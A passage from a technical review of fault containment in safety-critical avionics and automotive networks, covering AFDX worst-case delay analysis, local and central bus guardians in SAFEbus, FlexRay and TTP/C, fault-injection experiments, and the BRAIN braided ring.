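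The delay between two programs can be much longer than the delay in the network. According to Gutiérrez and colleagues, if a program writes at most once per BAG, the sending end system can hold a short message for up to one BAG, plus the permitted jitter, plus 150 µs for the hardware. For the flight manager's link to the display, this limit is about 8.25 ms, several times the longest wait at the port with 20 links.

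### Why most frames arrive much sooner

Ridouard and colleagues compared the bound with simulated delays for a link that crosses one switch. They increased the load on the output port by adding links from the same three computers. The simulated figure is the delay that only one frame in 10,000 exceeds.

| Load on the output port | Simulated delay (µs) | Worst-case bound (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 103 |
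| 12% | 48 | 500 |
| 32% | 61 | 1,293 |
| 51% | 80 | 2,086 |

At the highest load, the bound is 26 times the simulated delay. Much of the difference arises because the worst case is rare. AFDX computers have no common clock, so their frames drift in and out of step, and hundreds of links almost never send at the same moment, although they could. Frames would still exceed the simulated delay fairly often in an aircraft. A link with a BAG of 8 ms can send 450,000 frames an hour, so if one frame in 10,000 exceeds that delay, about 45 would do so every hour.

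But part of the difference is error in the calculation, which engineers call pessimism. The bound of 2,086 µs is calculated as if 307 of the smallest frames reach the port at the same instant. These frames come over only three cables, and each cable carries one frame at a time, so the frames on each cable must arrive one after another. When the calculation includes this limit, the longest delay falls to about 1,200 µs.

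The error can grow over several switches because the simplest calculation adds up worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose the 20 links in the earlier example continue over a single cable to a second switch and all leave it through the same port. The simplest calculation adds a second collision of all 20 frames, for a total of about 2.2 ms. But the frames arrive at the second switch one by one, exactly as fast as the port can forward them. If there is no other traffic, the last frame leaves about 1.1 ms after the original burst.

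### Tightening the bounds

Engineers correct this error by grouping the links that share a cable and limiting each group's combined traffic to the cable's speed. Bauer and colleagues report that grouping lowered the bounds on an industrial network by 25 percent on average. Grouping is also safe when computers fail, because even a babbling end system can't put two frames on a cable at once.

The straight line of the arrival curve also makes the bounds pessimistic, because frames arrive whole. A stepped curve describes them better, but the calculation takes longer. Boyer and colleagues tested both kinds of curve on 100 randomly generated networks. They compared each bound with a long delay that they knew could occur, so the true worst case had to lie between the two. On average, the bounds were at most 31 percent too high with straight lines and at most 16 percent too high with steps. For individual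 links, the gap could exceed 75 percent.

The trajectory approach avoids adding up separate worst cases by following one frame along its whole path and working out which other frames could delay it. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, every frame takes 40 µs to send. The frame they follow is sent three times, by its computer and two switches, and may have to wait for one other frame at the first switch and three at the second:

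3 × 40 + 4 × 40 + 2 × 16 = 312 µs

Two of the frames at the second switch come over the same cable, so they can't both arrive at the critical moment. Counting only one of them reduces the bound to 272 µs.

On an industrial network with about 1,000 virtual links, the trajectory approach gave bounds 10 percent lower on average than those from network calculus, and up to 34 percent lower. But for 8 percent of the paths, its bounds were up to 18 percent higher. It did worst on links with small frames because it counts one frame twice at each step and has to assume that this frame is the largest present. Bauer and colleagues suggested using both methods and keeping the lower bound for each path.

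That is safe only if both methods are correct, and the trajectory approach was not. Benammar, Ridouard and colleagues (2017), in *Forward End-To-End delay Analysis for AFDX networks*, report that other researchers found rare cases where its bound fell below the true worst case. *The Trajectory approach for AFDX FIFO networks revisited and corrected* traced the error and proposed a repair, but Benammar and colleagues object that nobody had formally proved the repaired version either. For certification, a bound slightly too low is far worse than one much too high, because it may lead designers to approve a network that can miss its deadlines.

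Benammar and colleagues offer a replacement method with a proof. It goes through the ports in order and calculates the earliest and latest times a frame can reach each one. The difference between these times is the link's jitter at that port. In any period, the link can bring at most as many frames to the port as a frame-based token bucket with that jitter allowance would admit. They use this maximum to calculate the longest queue at the port, and then use the queue length to calculate the latest time a frame can reach the next port.

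A program with bugs can produce wrong results even when the theory behind it is correct. Boyer, Fejoz and Merz (2014) therefore had the analysis software record each step of its calculation so that Isabelle, a separate proof-checking program, could verify the result.

Engineers can reduce the bounds further by also taking each computer's own timetable into account. An end system can send its links' frames at staggered times, called offsets. Li and colleagues tested a simple rule that takes the links in order of BAG, shortest first, and puts each in the middle of the least busy interval. Assuming that every link sends at strictly regular intervals, the rule cut the bounds by 49 percent on average, close to the 53 percent they calculated as the maximum for any choice of offsets.

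These reductions weaken fault containment. The switch checks the rate of each link but not the timing of one link relative to another. If a faulty end system ignores its offsets and sends one frame on every link in quick succession, all the frames can pass the token buckets. Other computers' frames may then wait longer than the calculated bound. A bound that uses offsets is valid only while the senders keep to them, and policing in the switch is meant to remove this kind of dependence on senders.

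Scheffler's calculation treats the switches along a path as a single unit and includes the limits that cables and senders impose on groups of links. In most of 130 test configurations, its bounds were lower than those of the best earlier method, by up to 9.13 percent. In *Robust Priority Assignment applied to AFDX networks*, Pignaton de Freitas and Azeredo da Rocha (2025) instead adjust the network's settings, choosing link priorities so that the most vulnerable links can tolerate more interference from other traffic.

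### What the guarantee costs

AFDX networks leave most of their capacity unused. Li and colleagues put the overall load on their industrial network at about 10 percent and say designers keep it this low so that the switches' buffers never overflow. In the Airbus test configuration that Ridouard and colleagues describe, most cables carry less than 15 percent of their capacity, and none carries more than 21 percent.

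The strictest latency limit in the Thales network is 1 ms. The port with 20 links has a bound of 1,048 µs, so it would fail that limit even though its load is only 13 percent. The designers would have to shorten the frames, move some links to another port or find a way to calculate a tighter bound. A pessimistic calculation can therefore lead to extra switches and cables, which add weight to the aircraft.

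The jitter rule also limits how much of the line can be used. In *Improving Bandwidth Utilization With Deterministic Delivery Guarantees in AFDX through Traffic Phase-Shifting*, Mancuso, Louis and Caccamo calculate that the 500 µs cap leaves room for only four links with 1,500-byte frames and a BAG of 1 ms, which use 49 percent of the line. With small frames, the links can use only 40 percent. The paper applies the cap to queues in the switch, whereas ARINC sets it for the output of the end system, so the result applies better to the cable leaving a computer than to cables between switches. Even on the cable leaving a computer, the cap can't explain loads as low as 10 percent.

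### A limit on delay but no promise of delivery

The delay bound applies only to frames that arrive, and Scarduelli and colleagues stress that AFDX does not guarantee delivery. If the calculation is right and the buffers are large enough, congestion causes no frame loss, but electrical interference can still corrupt both copies of a frame, and policing deliberately discards frames.

AFDX does not resend lost frames. This hardly matters for a sensor reading, because a newer value soon follows. A program that needs every message must handle its own acknowledgements and retransmissions, which count against the link's normal allowance. On the keyboard link, a retransmitted frame must leave at least 32 ms after the original, about 70 times the longest time a frame takes to cross the network.

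## Bus guardians placed beside each node

AFDX can police every sender because each one has its own cable to a switch. On a shared bus, a signal reaches all the nodes as soon as it leaves the sender, so any check has to happen before it leaves. A local bus guardian makes this check at the node itself. The check is simpler than an AFDX switch's because it covers only whether it is the node's turn to send, not the size or rate of its messages.

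### Slots, rounds and the guardian's cycle

On a time-triggered bus, designers divide time into slots and assign each slot to one sender. After every sender has had a turn, a new round begins. Suppose six nodes, A to F, share a bus and each has a 1-millisecond slot. A round then takes 6 ms, and node C may send between 2 and 3 ms after each round starts.

The nodes' clocks never agree exactly. In *TTP* (1994), which describes the protocol behind TTA, Kopetz and Grünsteidl expect them to stay within a few microseconds of each other. *A Network-Agnostic Approach to Enforcing Collision-Free Time-Triggered Communication* (2023) explains that a sender allows for this by pausing at the start of its slot for as long as the largest possible clock difference, so that every receiver's clock has also reached the slot before transmission begins.

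The guardian controls the bus driver, the circuit that puts the node's signal on the wire, so the node can transmit only when the guardian has switched the driver on. *The Babbling Idiot in Event-triggered Real-time Systems*, by Broster and Burns, describes an arrangement in which the driver is normally off, though the node can always listen. To send a message, the node first sends its guardian a request. The guardian keeps time and has its own copy of the schedule, so it can check whether the node's slot has come. If it has, the guardian switches the driver on, then off again afterwards.

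Suppose the clocks in the example agree to within 5 µs. C's guardian opens at 2.000 ms and closes at 3.000 ms by its own clock. C starts sending at 2.005 ms by its clock and must finish by 2.995 ms. These margins limit a frame to 990 µs, but they prevent a guardian whose clock is slightly fast or slow from cutting off part of a correct frame. The next sender, D, also waits 5 µs at the start of its slot, and by then C's guardian has closed. If C starts to babble, it can fill its own millisecond of each round with noise, but the other five slots stay clear. The guardian still lets through a wrong altitude sent at the right time, as AFDX would.

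### What makes a guardian independent

Rushby requires the guardian to fail independently of the interface it guards, have independent access to the schedule, and have independent knowledge of the time. If one damaged part could disable both the guardian and the interface, the guardian might fail just as the node begins to babble. If both read the same copy of the schedule, one corrupted entry could make the node send in the wrong slot and make the guardian allow it. A shared clock that runs fast would have the same effect.

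Independent time is the hardest of these to provide. Broster and Burns point out that two separate clocks drift apart, so they must be kept synchronized, which creates a new dependence. If each clock can gain or lose 100 µs per second, two of them can drift apart by 200 µs per second and use up a 5 µs allowance in 25 ms, or about four rounds. A guardian can correct its clock by following the other nodes' messages on the bus, but it then needs a receiver and most of the protocol's logic. Taking the time from its own node is much simpler, but a fault in the node can then give the guardian the wrong time.

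Guardians also fail. One that is stuck shut silences its own node, which the other nodes detect within a round. A guardian that is stuck open has no visible effect while its node works correctly, because the node sends only in its own slot anyway. Suppose a guardian sticks open once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that it is already stuck open. This is still good protection, since at least 999 in 1,000 babbling nodes would have a working guardian, but only if node failures and guardian failures are independent.

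### From FTMP to Temple's guardian

Broster and Burns trace the idea to FTMP, a fault-tolerant multiprocessor for aircraft that its designers described in 1978. FTMP used guardians to connect its computers safely to a redundant bus. Delta-4, a later European research project, used a similar device called a network attachment controller. The controller was the node's only connection to the network, so it had to handle the whole protocol and be highly reliable.

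Kopetz and Grünsteidl originally designed TTP to rely on each node's internal checks to make it fail-silent. Pfeifer and von Henke later called the protocol's fault hypothesis "rather optimistic" in *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*.

*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) describes how researchers tested fail-silence on MARS, the prototype from which TTP and TTA developed. Five MARS nodes ran a program that keeps a ball rolling in a circle on a tilting plate, using simulated camera data. The researchers disturbed one node with heavy-ion radiation, false signals on chip pins, electromagnetic interference or corrupted software. A second node did the same work undisturbed, and a third compared their messages.

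Kopetz and Bauer write in *The Time-Triggered Architecture* that fault-injection experiments on the prototype made the need for an independent guardian evident. In the MARS runs with physical faults, no node disrupted the others' traffic. But each node already had a simple guard, a "time slice controller" that monitored when the node wrote to the bus. The controller sat on the same circuit board as the processors it guarded. The experiments may therefore be better evidence of the need for independence than of how often nodes babble.

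Broster and Burns cite Christopher Temple's 1998 paper *Avoiding the babbling-idiot failure in a time-triggered communication system* for the guardian that TTP adopted, which connects a node to the bus only at the node's scheduled times. By 1998, the Boeing 777 was already flying with a different kind of schedule-based guardian.

### SAFEbus: two complete interfaces per node

On SAFEbus, which Hoyme and Driscoll designed at Honeywell, the two interfaces of each node also act as each other's guardians. Each interface has its own copy of the schedule, in a memory that the aircraft's application programs can't reach (Hoyme and Driscoll 1993, *SAFEbus*). According to Rushby, each also synchronizes its own clock. Each interface controls the other's drivers, so if either calculates that the node should be silent, neither can transmit.

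Pairing the interfaces also catches wrong data. SAFEbus has four sets of lines, and each interface in a pair drives two of them. Receivers compare what the two interfaces sent and accept a message only if the copies are identical bit for bit. The sending node also checks what appeared on the bus.

If a pair of interfaces transmitted in another node's window, receivers would soon detect the collision. The four sets of lines carry the same data in different codes, and two of them always carry opposite bits. Each line acts as an OR gate, so it shows a 1 if any sender puts a 1 on it. If one node sends a 0 (0 on the first line and 1 on its opposite) while another sends a 1 (1 on the first line and 0 on its opposite), both lines show 1, a combination that no correct sender produces.

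A faulty interface could also disturb the bus during synchronization. At scheduled moments, all the interfaces hold their clock lines active for four bit-times, and every node sets its clock by the end of the combined pulse. A faulty interface could hold its lines active for longer and delay the end of the pulse for every node. Its partner limits the delay by cutting it off when the window closes. The faulty interface also drives only two of the four sets of lines, and each receiver combines the pulses from all four in a way that tolerates the late ones.

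The schedule also makes SAFEbus efficient, because messages carry no addresses and nodes never compete for the bus. The bus sends two bits at a time, so a 32-bit message takes 16 clock periods, and the gap before the next message is typically two to four periods. With a two-period gap, data fills 16 of every 18 periods, or 89 percent. Hoyme and Driscoll give a figure of 10 to 30 percent for most other serial protocols when messages are short.

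Boeing required the chance of a bus error reaching a program undetected to be below one in a billion per hour. In *SAFEbus*, a later account, Paulitsch and Driscoll say that the bus's checks cover nearly every fault in all its components, and that no other standard for this kind of network achieves this. Driscoll helped design the bus, so their assessment is not independent. Several airlines told Aviation Today (2001) that the bus was relatively free of problems. Their reports are good evidence that it is reliable, but little evidence of how it behaves when a node babbles, which is rare.

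Pairing doesn't protect against a wrong schedule. A software tool generates the tables for all the interfaces from one database, so an error there could give both members of a pair the same wrong instruction. Pairing is also expensive. Rushby put the cost at a few hundred dollars per node in 2001, which is acceptable in an airliner but not in a mass-produced car.

### FlexRay: a guardian on paper

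FlexRay is a bus for cars that BMW, DaimlerChrysler, Motorola and Philips began to develop around 2000. Its designers meant it to have guardians. The patent application *FlexRay communication protocol* lists the bus guardian as one of five parts of every node, along with the host computer, communication controller, bus driver and power supply. According to Rushby, early diagrams showed two guardians per node, which shared a chip and a power supply with the controller.

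In its later draft, the consortium asked for a more independent guardian. Kordes, Vermeulen and colleagues explain in *Startup error detection and containment to improve the robustness of hybrid FlexRay networks* that the guardian needs its own clock synchronization and therefore most of the functions of a FlexRay controller. Each node would in effect contain two controllers, one of which never sends anything.

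Apparently nobody brought such a guardian to market. Vector, which supplies tools for car networks, says on a training page last changed in April 2018 that the specifications for guardians at the node and in the hub were both still preliminary, and that nobody had implemented either. In 2014, Kordes and colleagues from the chipmaker NXP and the University of Siegen designed both kinds, tested them in simulation and calculated how much chip area they would need. FlexRay's published architecture therefore includes guardians, but a car that uses FlexRay may not have them.

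Even the specified guardian would have protected only the static segment of each FlexRay cycle, which has fixed slots, and not the event-triggered dynamic segment. *Enforcing Fail-Silence in the Entire FlexRay Communication Cycle* (2007) points out this gap and proposes a new guardian for the whole cycle. Vector explains that in the dynamic segment, the standard guardian can only let a node send throughout or forbid it to send at all.

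Starting the network is also difficult because a guardian can't enforce slots until the nodes agree on the time. Kordes and colleagues studied a node that leads the startup but keeps resetting itself, so that the others repeatedly abandon their attempts. They also studied a "deaf" node, which can't detect that another node has already begun and transmits over it. Their guardians detect these faults by following the startup sequence, then silence the faulty node. After startup, the guardians detect babbling by counting errors and act when the count passes a set limit. Some of the babble therefore reaches the bus before the node loses access, unlike with a guardian that keeps the driver off outside the node's slot.

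### The local TTP/C guardian

TTP/C is the version of TTP that TTA uses for safety-critical work. Kopetz and Bauer say the ideal guardians for its bus version are fully separate units, each with its own clock, power supply and means of synchronization. The guardians should also be some distance from the node, so that a fire or impact can't destroy both. A node with a guardian for each of its two bus lines would then need three chips, three clocks and three power supplies, which Kopetz and Bauer consider too expensive for mass-market products.

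In the prototype, the guardians share a chip with the node. Rushby reports that they have their own oscillator and their own copy of the schedule, but can't synchronize by themselves. The node's controller sends them a start signal at the beginning of each round, and they count the time from that signal to the node's slot. The controller and the guardians also share a power supply, and most of the guardian circuitry serves both bus lines.

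| Design | Guardian's schedule | Guardian's knowledge of time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEbus | Own copy | Synchronizes independently | Second complete interface |
| FlexRay, as specified | Own copy | Ideally synchronizes independently | Same chip and power supply in early diagrams |
| TTP/C bus, ideal | Own copy | Synchronizes independently | Separate chip and power supply |
| TTP/C bus, prototype | Own copy | Own oscillator, but start signal from the node | Same chip and power supply |

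The prototype's guardian handles the simplest kind of babbling well, in which the controller transmits constantly but still gives its start signal on time. The guardian opens for the right slot and blocks everything else. Because the guardian has its own oscillator, a sudden fault in the controller's clock doesn't change how the guardian measures time. Its weak point is that it relies on the controller for the start signal.

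### When the start signal is wrong

Suppose C's controller in the six-node example develops a fault and gives its guardian the start signal 1 ms early. The guardian correctly waits 2 ms and opens, but this is only 1 ms into the round, during B's slot. If C transmits, its signal collides with B's and corrupts both frames. The second bus line doesn't help, because the guardian has opened both lines at the same wrong time.

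The other nodes detect the damage almost at once, without needing an error message, because the schedule specifies when each frame is due. They receive nothing usable in B's slot and then nothing at all in C's, because C has already sent and its guardian has closed. A, D, E and F then remove both B and C from the common list of working nodes that TTP/C's membership service keeps.

The nodes can also detect whether their membership lists agree. In Kopetz and Grünsteidl's protocol, each sender calculates its frame's checksum over the data and its own record of the time, the operating mode and the membership. If the receiver's record differs, the checksum fails and the receiver discards the frame. When records conflict, the majority's record is used. C may have recorded its frame as sent correctly, but no other node acknowledges it, so the protocol requires C to shut down. If C is too badly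 damaged to follow the protocol, the other nodes continue without it.

One fault has removed two nodes, one of which was working correctly. B can restart, test itself and apply to rejoin, but it may not succeed if C is still transmitting in B's slot. Rushby says that TTA needs at least four working nodes to tolerate a further fault. The cluster of six has exactly four left, while a cluster of five would have only three. If C had transmitted in an unused slot, only C would have dropped out.

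C can't easily do the same to D or E. The guardian tightly limits how far the start signal may move, so it would reject another sudden shift of a whole slot. Until the guardian's timing shifts again, C can transmit only in B's slot, which the remaining nodes no longer use. The limit also applies to the first wrong signal, so Rushby considers the whole scenario extremely improbable.

His argument is convincing for a sudden jump but less so for a gradual shift. Suppose the limit is 10 µs per round, and C's signal comes 10 µs earlier each time. After 100 rounds, or 0.6 seconds, the guardian's window has moved by a whole slot, although every change was within the limit. The other nodes would have excluded C long before then because its frames no longer arrived on time, but C could still transmit. The guardian would miss the shift if it compared each signal only with the previous one. If it added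 up the changes, it would detect the shift using its own oscillator, because a gain of 10 µs every 6 ms is far more than a working clock can drift.

A random fault is unlikely to produce such a steady shift, although a failing clock might. But *A Network-Agnostic Approach to Enforcing Collision-Free Time-Triggered Communication* concludes that the local TTP guardian can't rule out collisions if the node turns malicious. It proposes SyncGuard, a guardian that also receives its time messages through the node it guards, but can check that they are authentic and can reset the node to a known good state. SyncGuard corrects its clock in the short period after each reset, when the node is probably still clean. It needs no network interface of its own, but it uses some of the bus's capacity.

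Kopetz and Bauer consider guardians on the node's own chip good enough for a system with a safe state, such as a train that can stop, because TTA can detect an error and bring the system to that state. For systems that must keep working, such as the controls of an aircraft in flight, they recommend moving the guardians from the nodes to the hub of a star-shaped network.

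## Central guardians and what fault-injection tests showed

In the star-shaped version of TTA, each node has a cable to each of two hubs. Each hub carries one of the two channels and contains a guardian. A frame from one node reaches the others only if the hub copies it onto their cables, so a hub that stores the schedule can block whatever a node sends outside its slot. The layout resembles AFDX, except that the hub checks when a frame arrives, while an AFDX switch checks the rate.

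### One guardian per channel

A cluster of six nodes with two bus lines needs 12 local guardians. A star needs only two central guardians, however many nodes it has, so it is more practical to give each one the independence that the local guardian in the TTP/C prototype lacked. *Handling errors in an error-tolerant distributed computer system* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2006), a patent on the design, describes a hub with its own power supply and its own clock synchronization. No single node supplies the hub's start signal, so a node can't use that signal to shift the guardian's window into another node's slot. The hub can also be placed at a safe distance from the nodes.

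The drawback of a central guardian is that it replaces a passive wire with an active device. A failed hub takes a whole channel away from every node, while a local guardian that sticks shut takes only one line away from one node. TTA therefore needs both hubs, and critical messages must travel through both.

In *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Kopetz (2004) assumes that a failed hub may stop passing messages on but can't create them. Otherwise, a faulty hub could send its own valid frame while the other hub delivered the genuine one, leaving receivers with two different frames for the same slot. To prevent this, the patent describes a hub that has no means of calculating a checksum or determining the correct frame length, so it could produce a valid frame only by accident. With a 24-bit checksum, about one random frame in 17 million would pass that check, and the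 frame would also need the right length, coding and timing.

### Signals that only some receivers accept

A hub can block constant babbling fairly easily, but slightly-off-specification (SOS) faults cause more trouble. In an SOS fault, a signal's voltage, timing or both are just outside the range that the specification allows. The weak transmitter described earlier, whose voltage some nodes read as 0 and others as 1, has this kind of fault.

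Every working receiver accepts signals within the specified range and rejects very bad ones. Most also accept signals slightly outside the range, but this extra margin differs from one receiver to the next, so there is a narrow band where working receivers disagree. A failing power supply, a faulty clock or an ageing part can push a sender into this band.

Kopetz gives the example of a car with electronic brakes. The left wheels accept a marginal brake command and the right wheels reject it, so the car turns. Sending the command on both channels doesn't help if the same faulty clock times both copies.

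In TTA, such a disagreement can also remove healthy nodes from the network. Suppose node C in a cluster of six sends a marginal frame that A, B and D accept but E and F reject. Four nodes, including C itself, now list C as working, and two don't. Because the frame check depends on this list, the two groups start rejecting each other's frames. E and F soon detect that they are in the minority and have to restart, while C, which caused the problem, stays in the network.

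According to the patent, the membership algorithm detects an SOS fault within two rounds. But in the TTP/C prototype of the time, such faults were classed with nearly simultaneous double faults, which are also very rare and fall outside TTA's single-fault hypothesis.

### How the hub settles the matter

A central guardian turns a marginal message into one that all receivers accept or all reject. It reads the incoming signal and generates a fresh one, using its own power supply to remove marginal voltages and its own clock to remove irregular timing within the frame. If the guardian misreads a bit, it sends the same clear but wrong bit to every receiver, where the checksum normally exposes the error.

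Regenerating a frame that starts slightly too early or too late would not correct its start time, so the guardian applies a stricter timing limit than the receivers do. Suppose receivers accept a frame that starts between 0 and 30 µs after the slot opens, each by its own clock, and all clocks agree to within 5 µs. The patent requires the guardian's window to be narrower at each end by more than the clock difference, so it could run from 6 to 24 µs. Ignoring cable delay, the guardian handles frames as follows.

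| Start by the hub's clock | Start by the receivers' clocks | Without a guardian | With the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 µs | 10 to 20 µs | All accept | All accept |
| 23 µs | 18 to 28 µs | All accept | All accept |
| 29 µs | 24 to 34 µs | Some may accept, others reject | Guardian cuts the frame off, all reject |

A correct sender aims for the middle of the window, so ordinary clock differences don't cause the guardian to block it. At exactly 24 µs, the two hubs may disagree, and one may pass the frame while the other cuts it off. This does no harm because TTP/C counts a sender as working if a correct frame arrives on at least one channel. All receivers get the same complete frame from one hub and the same fragment from the other.

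Pfeifer and von Henke also explain that if a frame finishes very close to the end of its slot, some receivers may consider it late. The remedy is to make the slot long enough for any frame that starts on time to finish safely. Their guardian also compares the sender's record of the time and membership with its own and corrupts the frame if they differ. This protects a restarting node, which doesn't yet know the current position in the schedule, from a faulty node that sends it a false position.

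None of this strictly requires a hub. The patent also covers guardians beside the nodes, provided that they have independent clocks and power supplies.

### Injecting faults into a bus and a star

Researchers tested TTA by causing faults in one node and observing the others. Much of this work took place in FIT (Fault Injection for TTA), a European project. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project tried to validate the architecture experimentally on a prototype TTP/C controller chip.

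Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues (2003), in *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol*, exposed one node in bus clusters of four and five nodes to heavy ions, charged particles that disturb a chip's circuits. Faults in that node left the others with inconsistent information and put correct nodes, and even the whole cluster, at risk. The results also suggested that vulnerability depends on the number of nodes. Some of the failures were SOS faults, which Sivencrona (2004), in *On the Design and Validation of Fault Containment Regions*, says had previously been known only from theory.

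Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003) compared the two layouts in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*. They used heavy ions and software to introduce errors into a node. On the bus, both methods produced errors that spread from the faulty node to correct ones. The clusters could end up in inconsistent states, and the protocol then forced the nodes in the minority to restart, as in the example of E and F. They then repeated the experiments that had caused this spread, this time using a cluster with star couplers (their name for the hubs), and observed no spread.

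The comparison is strong because the researchers knew that these kinds of fault could defeat the bus. With arbitrary faults, a clean result might only have meant that the faults were harmless. However, the faults were in a node, not a hub, so the comparison supports the claim that a working hub contains node failures but provides little evidence about how hubs fail.

Kopetz summarizes the experience of several projects as the ratio of failures in which a node went silent to failures in which it disturbed the network's timing. He gives the figures as orders of magnitude.

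| Check on when nodes transmit | Silent failures for each disruptive one |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Local guardian | 1,000 |
| Central guardian | No disruptive failure observed |

Even at the ratio for local guardians, a fleet would have many network disturbances. Kopetz assumes that a node may suffer a temporary failure about once in 1,000 hours. Ten nodes would then have 100,000 such failures in the ten million flight hours of Rushby's fleet. About 2,000 of them would disturb the network without guardians, and about 100 with local guardians. Not all of these would endanger the aircraft, but a flight-control design can't rely on them being harmless.

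### An error that no guardian would have caught

In *Experiences during the Experimental Validation of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Blanc, Gracia and Gil tested the controller chip on a bus as part of the same project. They injected faults into a simulation of the chip and forced signals on the pins of real chips to 0 or 1. In the simulation of the first chip, 1.1 to 2.6 percent of the faults that took effect shut down the entire cluster, depending on which part of the chip they hit.

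A design error in the chip's clique avoidance algorithm, which is meant to stop nodes in a minority, caused the shutdown. A brief fault gave the first frame a wrong checksum, and the other nodes correctly rejected it. But the frame went out on only one channel, and in that situation the error made the algorithm stop every node. A central guardian would probably not have prevented the shutdown, because all the nodes already agreed that the frame was bad. TTTech, the manufacturer, corrected the error in the next chip.

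Blanc and colleagues then injected 4,000 faults into the simulation of the new chip. Of these, 1,121 took effect, and none brought the cluster down. At the first chip's failure rates, about 20 would have done so. The expected number is somewhat lower because the mistake mattered only for the first frame and some of the new faults came later, but the absence of failures is still good evidence that the correction worked.

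The tests on real chips also showed that a guardian has to keep a node's babble within its own slot, because babble that escaped could cause the cluster to exclude a healthy node. Babble at the edge of a slot could look different to different receivers. In another series, the researchers disturbed the local guardian's oscillator 1,000 times. The guardian detected the disturbance and no frames collided, although the node needed several rounds to rejoin. Faults in the memory shared by the node's processor and its controller produced wrong data in valid, correctly timed frames, which no guardian stops.

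### How much a result of zero can support

If each fault has a probability p of spreading, the chance that none of n independent faults spreads is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a result of zero is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

When 1,000 faults of one kind cause no failure, as with the disturbed oscillator, one can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such faults would. To show with the same confidence that a central guardian does better than the ratio of 1,000 to 1 for local guardians, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 node failures with no disruption.

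Proving the reliability that aircraft need would take far more testing. If ten nodes each fail temporarily once in 1,000 hours, there is a node failure every 100 hours. If any disruption counts as a bus failure, and the bus may fail at most 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, then at most one node failure in 100 million may disrupt it. Showing this would take about 300 million node failures without a disruption, or nine and a half years of testing at one failure per second.

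Kopetz reports millions of fault injections across several projects over more than ten years. Even if researchers had run all of them on the star, that would probably be about 100 times too few. The calculation also assumes that the injected faults resemble those in flight. Heavy ions and corrupted software may be good substitutes for radiation and failing memory, but are less obviously good ones for a corroded connector.

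Testing alone can't establish such reliability, so Kopetz bases the safety argument on both experiments, which show how components fail and how often, and a mathematical model of how the system handles those failures. Ademaj and colleagues' result is part of the experimental evidence. It supports the assumption that a hub contains a node's faults, but it can't establish a failure rate anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

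### What a computer-checked proof adds

Pfeifer and von Henke used PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof, to examine the reasoning behind guardians. They proved that TTP/C communication has three properties:

- Validity: if a correct node sends a correct frame, all correct receivers accept it.
- Agreement: if one correct receiver accepts a frame, all correct receivers accept it.
- Authenticity: a correct receiver accepts a frame only if the node scheduled for that slot sent it.

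An SOS fault violates Agreement. Strictly, Agreement and Authenticity hold on any working channel, while Validity requires the frame to get through on at least one channel.

They first proved these properties for a network without guardians, which required some optimistic assumptions about broken nodes. They then replaced those with assumptions about the guardians.

| What must hold | Without guardians | With guardians |
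|---|---|---|
| Sending outside a slot | Even a faulty node leaves at least one working channel clear | A working guardian passes on only the scheduled node's frames |
| Record of time and membership | Even a faulty node encodes it correctly | A working guardian corrupts a frame whose record differs from its own |
| Number of faulty nodes | At most one in any slot | No limit needed for these properties |
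| Channels | At least one works in every slot | At least one guardian works in every slot |
| Failed guardian | Does not apply | Passes on nothing |

With guardians, the proof no longer depends on how a faulty node behaves. This is a considerable gain because nobody can list all the ways a computer can break. Engineers can concentrate on the guardian, a much simpler device. But the proof relies on working nodes having synchronized clocks and agreeing on the membership, which other proofs have to establish.

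Pfeifer and von Henke had hoped to prove the stronger result that guardians convert every node failure into one of the failures TTP/C already assumes. This was too difficult, so they proved the three properties directly. That is enough for communication itself, but an algorithm that relies on the original assumptions in some other way would need its own proof.

The most questionable assumption concerns how guardians fail. The proof does not cover a guardian that loses its schedule and lets everything through, or a hub that generates a frame of its own. The second failure is hard to rule out completely. The patent tries to do so by withholding from the hub the information needed to build a valid frame, but the hub must still read frames well enough to check the sender's record of the time and membership. A hub that can check more of a frame may also contain more of the information needed to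 produce a valid one.

A guardian stuck open can go unnoticed, so in *Jet Engine Control Using Ethernet with a BRAIN*, Hall, Paulitsch and colleagues (2008) want protective circuits tested periodically, though they warn that such tests can be difficult to design. Fully testing a central guardian, for example, requires deliberately sending a message at the wrong time without disturbing the network if the guardian is broken.

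The proof covers both local and central guardians, as long as they perform the same checks, but it doesn't show that a hub is the better place for them. In the model, a bus channel counts as working only if all its local guardians work, while a star channel needs only one guardian. Suppose each guardian has an independent one in 1,000 chance of having failed. With six nodes, the chance that neither channel is fully working is about one in 28,000 on the bus and one in a million on the star. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the bus, because a local guardian stuck shut silences only its own node. The failures also may not be independent, and on the prototype's shared chip they were not.

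### A ring without hubs

*Ringing out Fault Tolerance* (Hall, Driscoll and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Braided Ring Availability Integrity Network (BRAIN), designed by engineers at Honeywell. Neighbouring nodes in BRAIN guard each other, which provides independent guardians without extra devices.

The nodes form a ring, and each has links to its two immediate neighbours and to the two nodes just beyond them. In a ring of six nodes, A to F, node C has links to A, B, D and E. This ring needs 12 links, the same number as two six-node stars, but no hubs. Each frame travels around the ring in both directions, passed from node to node.

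If C babbles, its signals reach only these four nodes directly, and the others get them only if a neighbour forwards them. The neighbours have their own clocks and copies of the schedule, so they can drop anything C sends outside its slot. Each neighbour is a complete computer in a different place with its own power supply, so it is far more independent of C than a guardian on C's chip.

The longer links also let nodes check what their neighbours forward. When A sends a frame, C gets one copy through B and another directly from A. If B alters the frame, the two copies differ. If A sends different versions in the two directions, nodes that receive both can detect the conflict.

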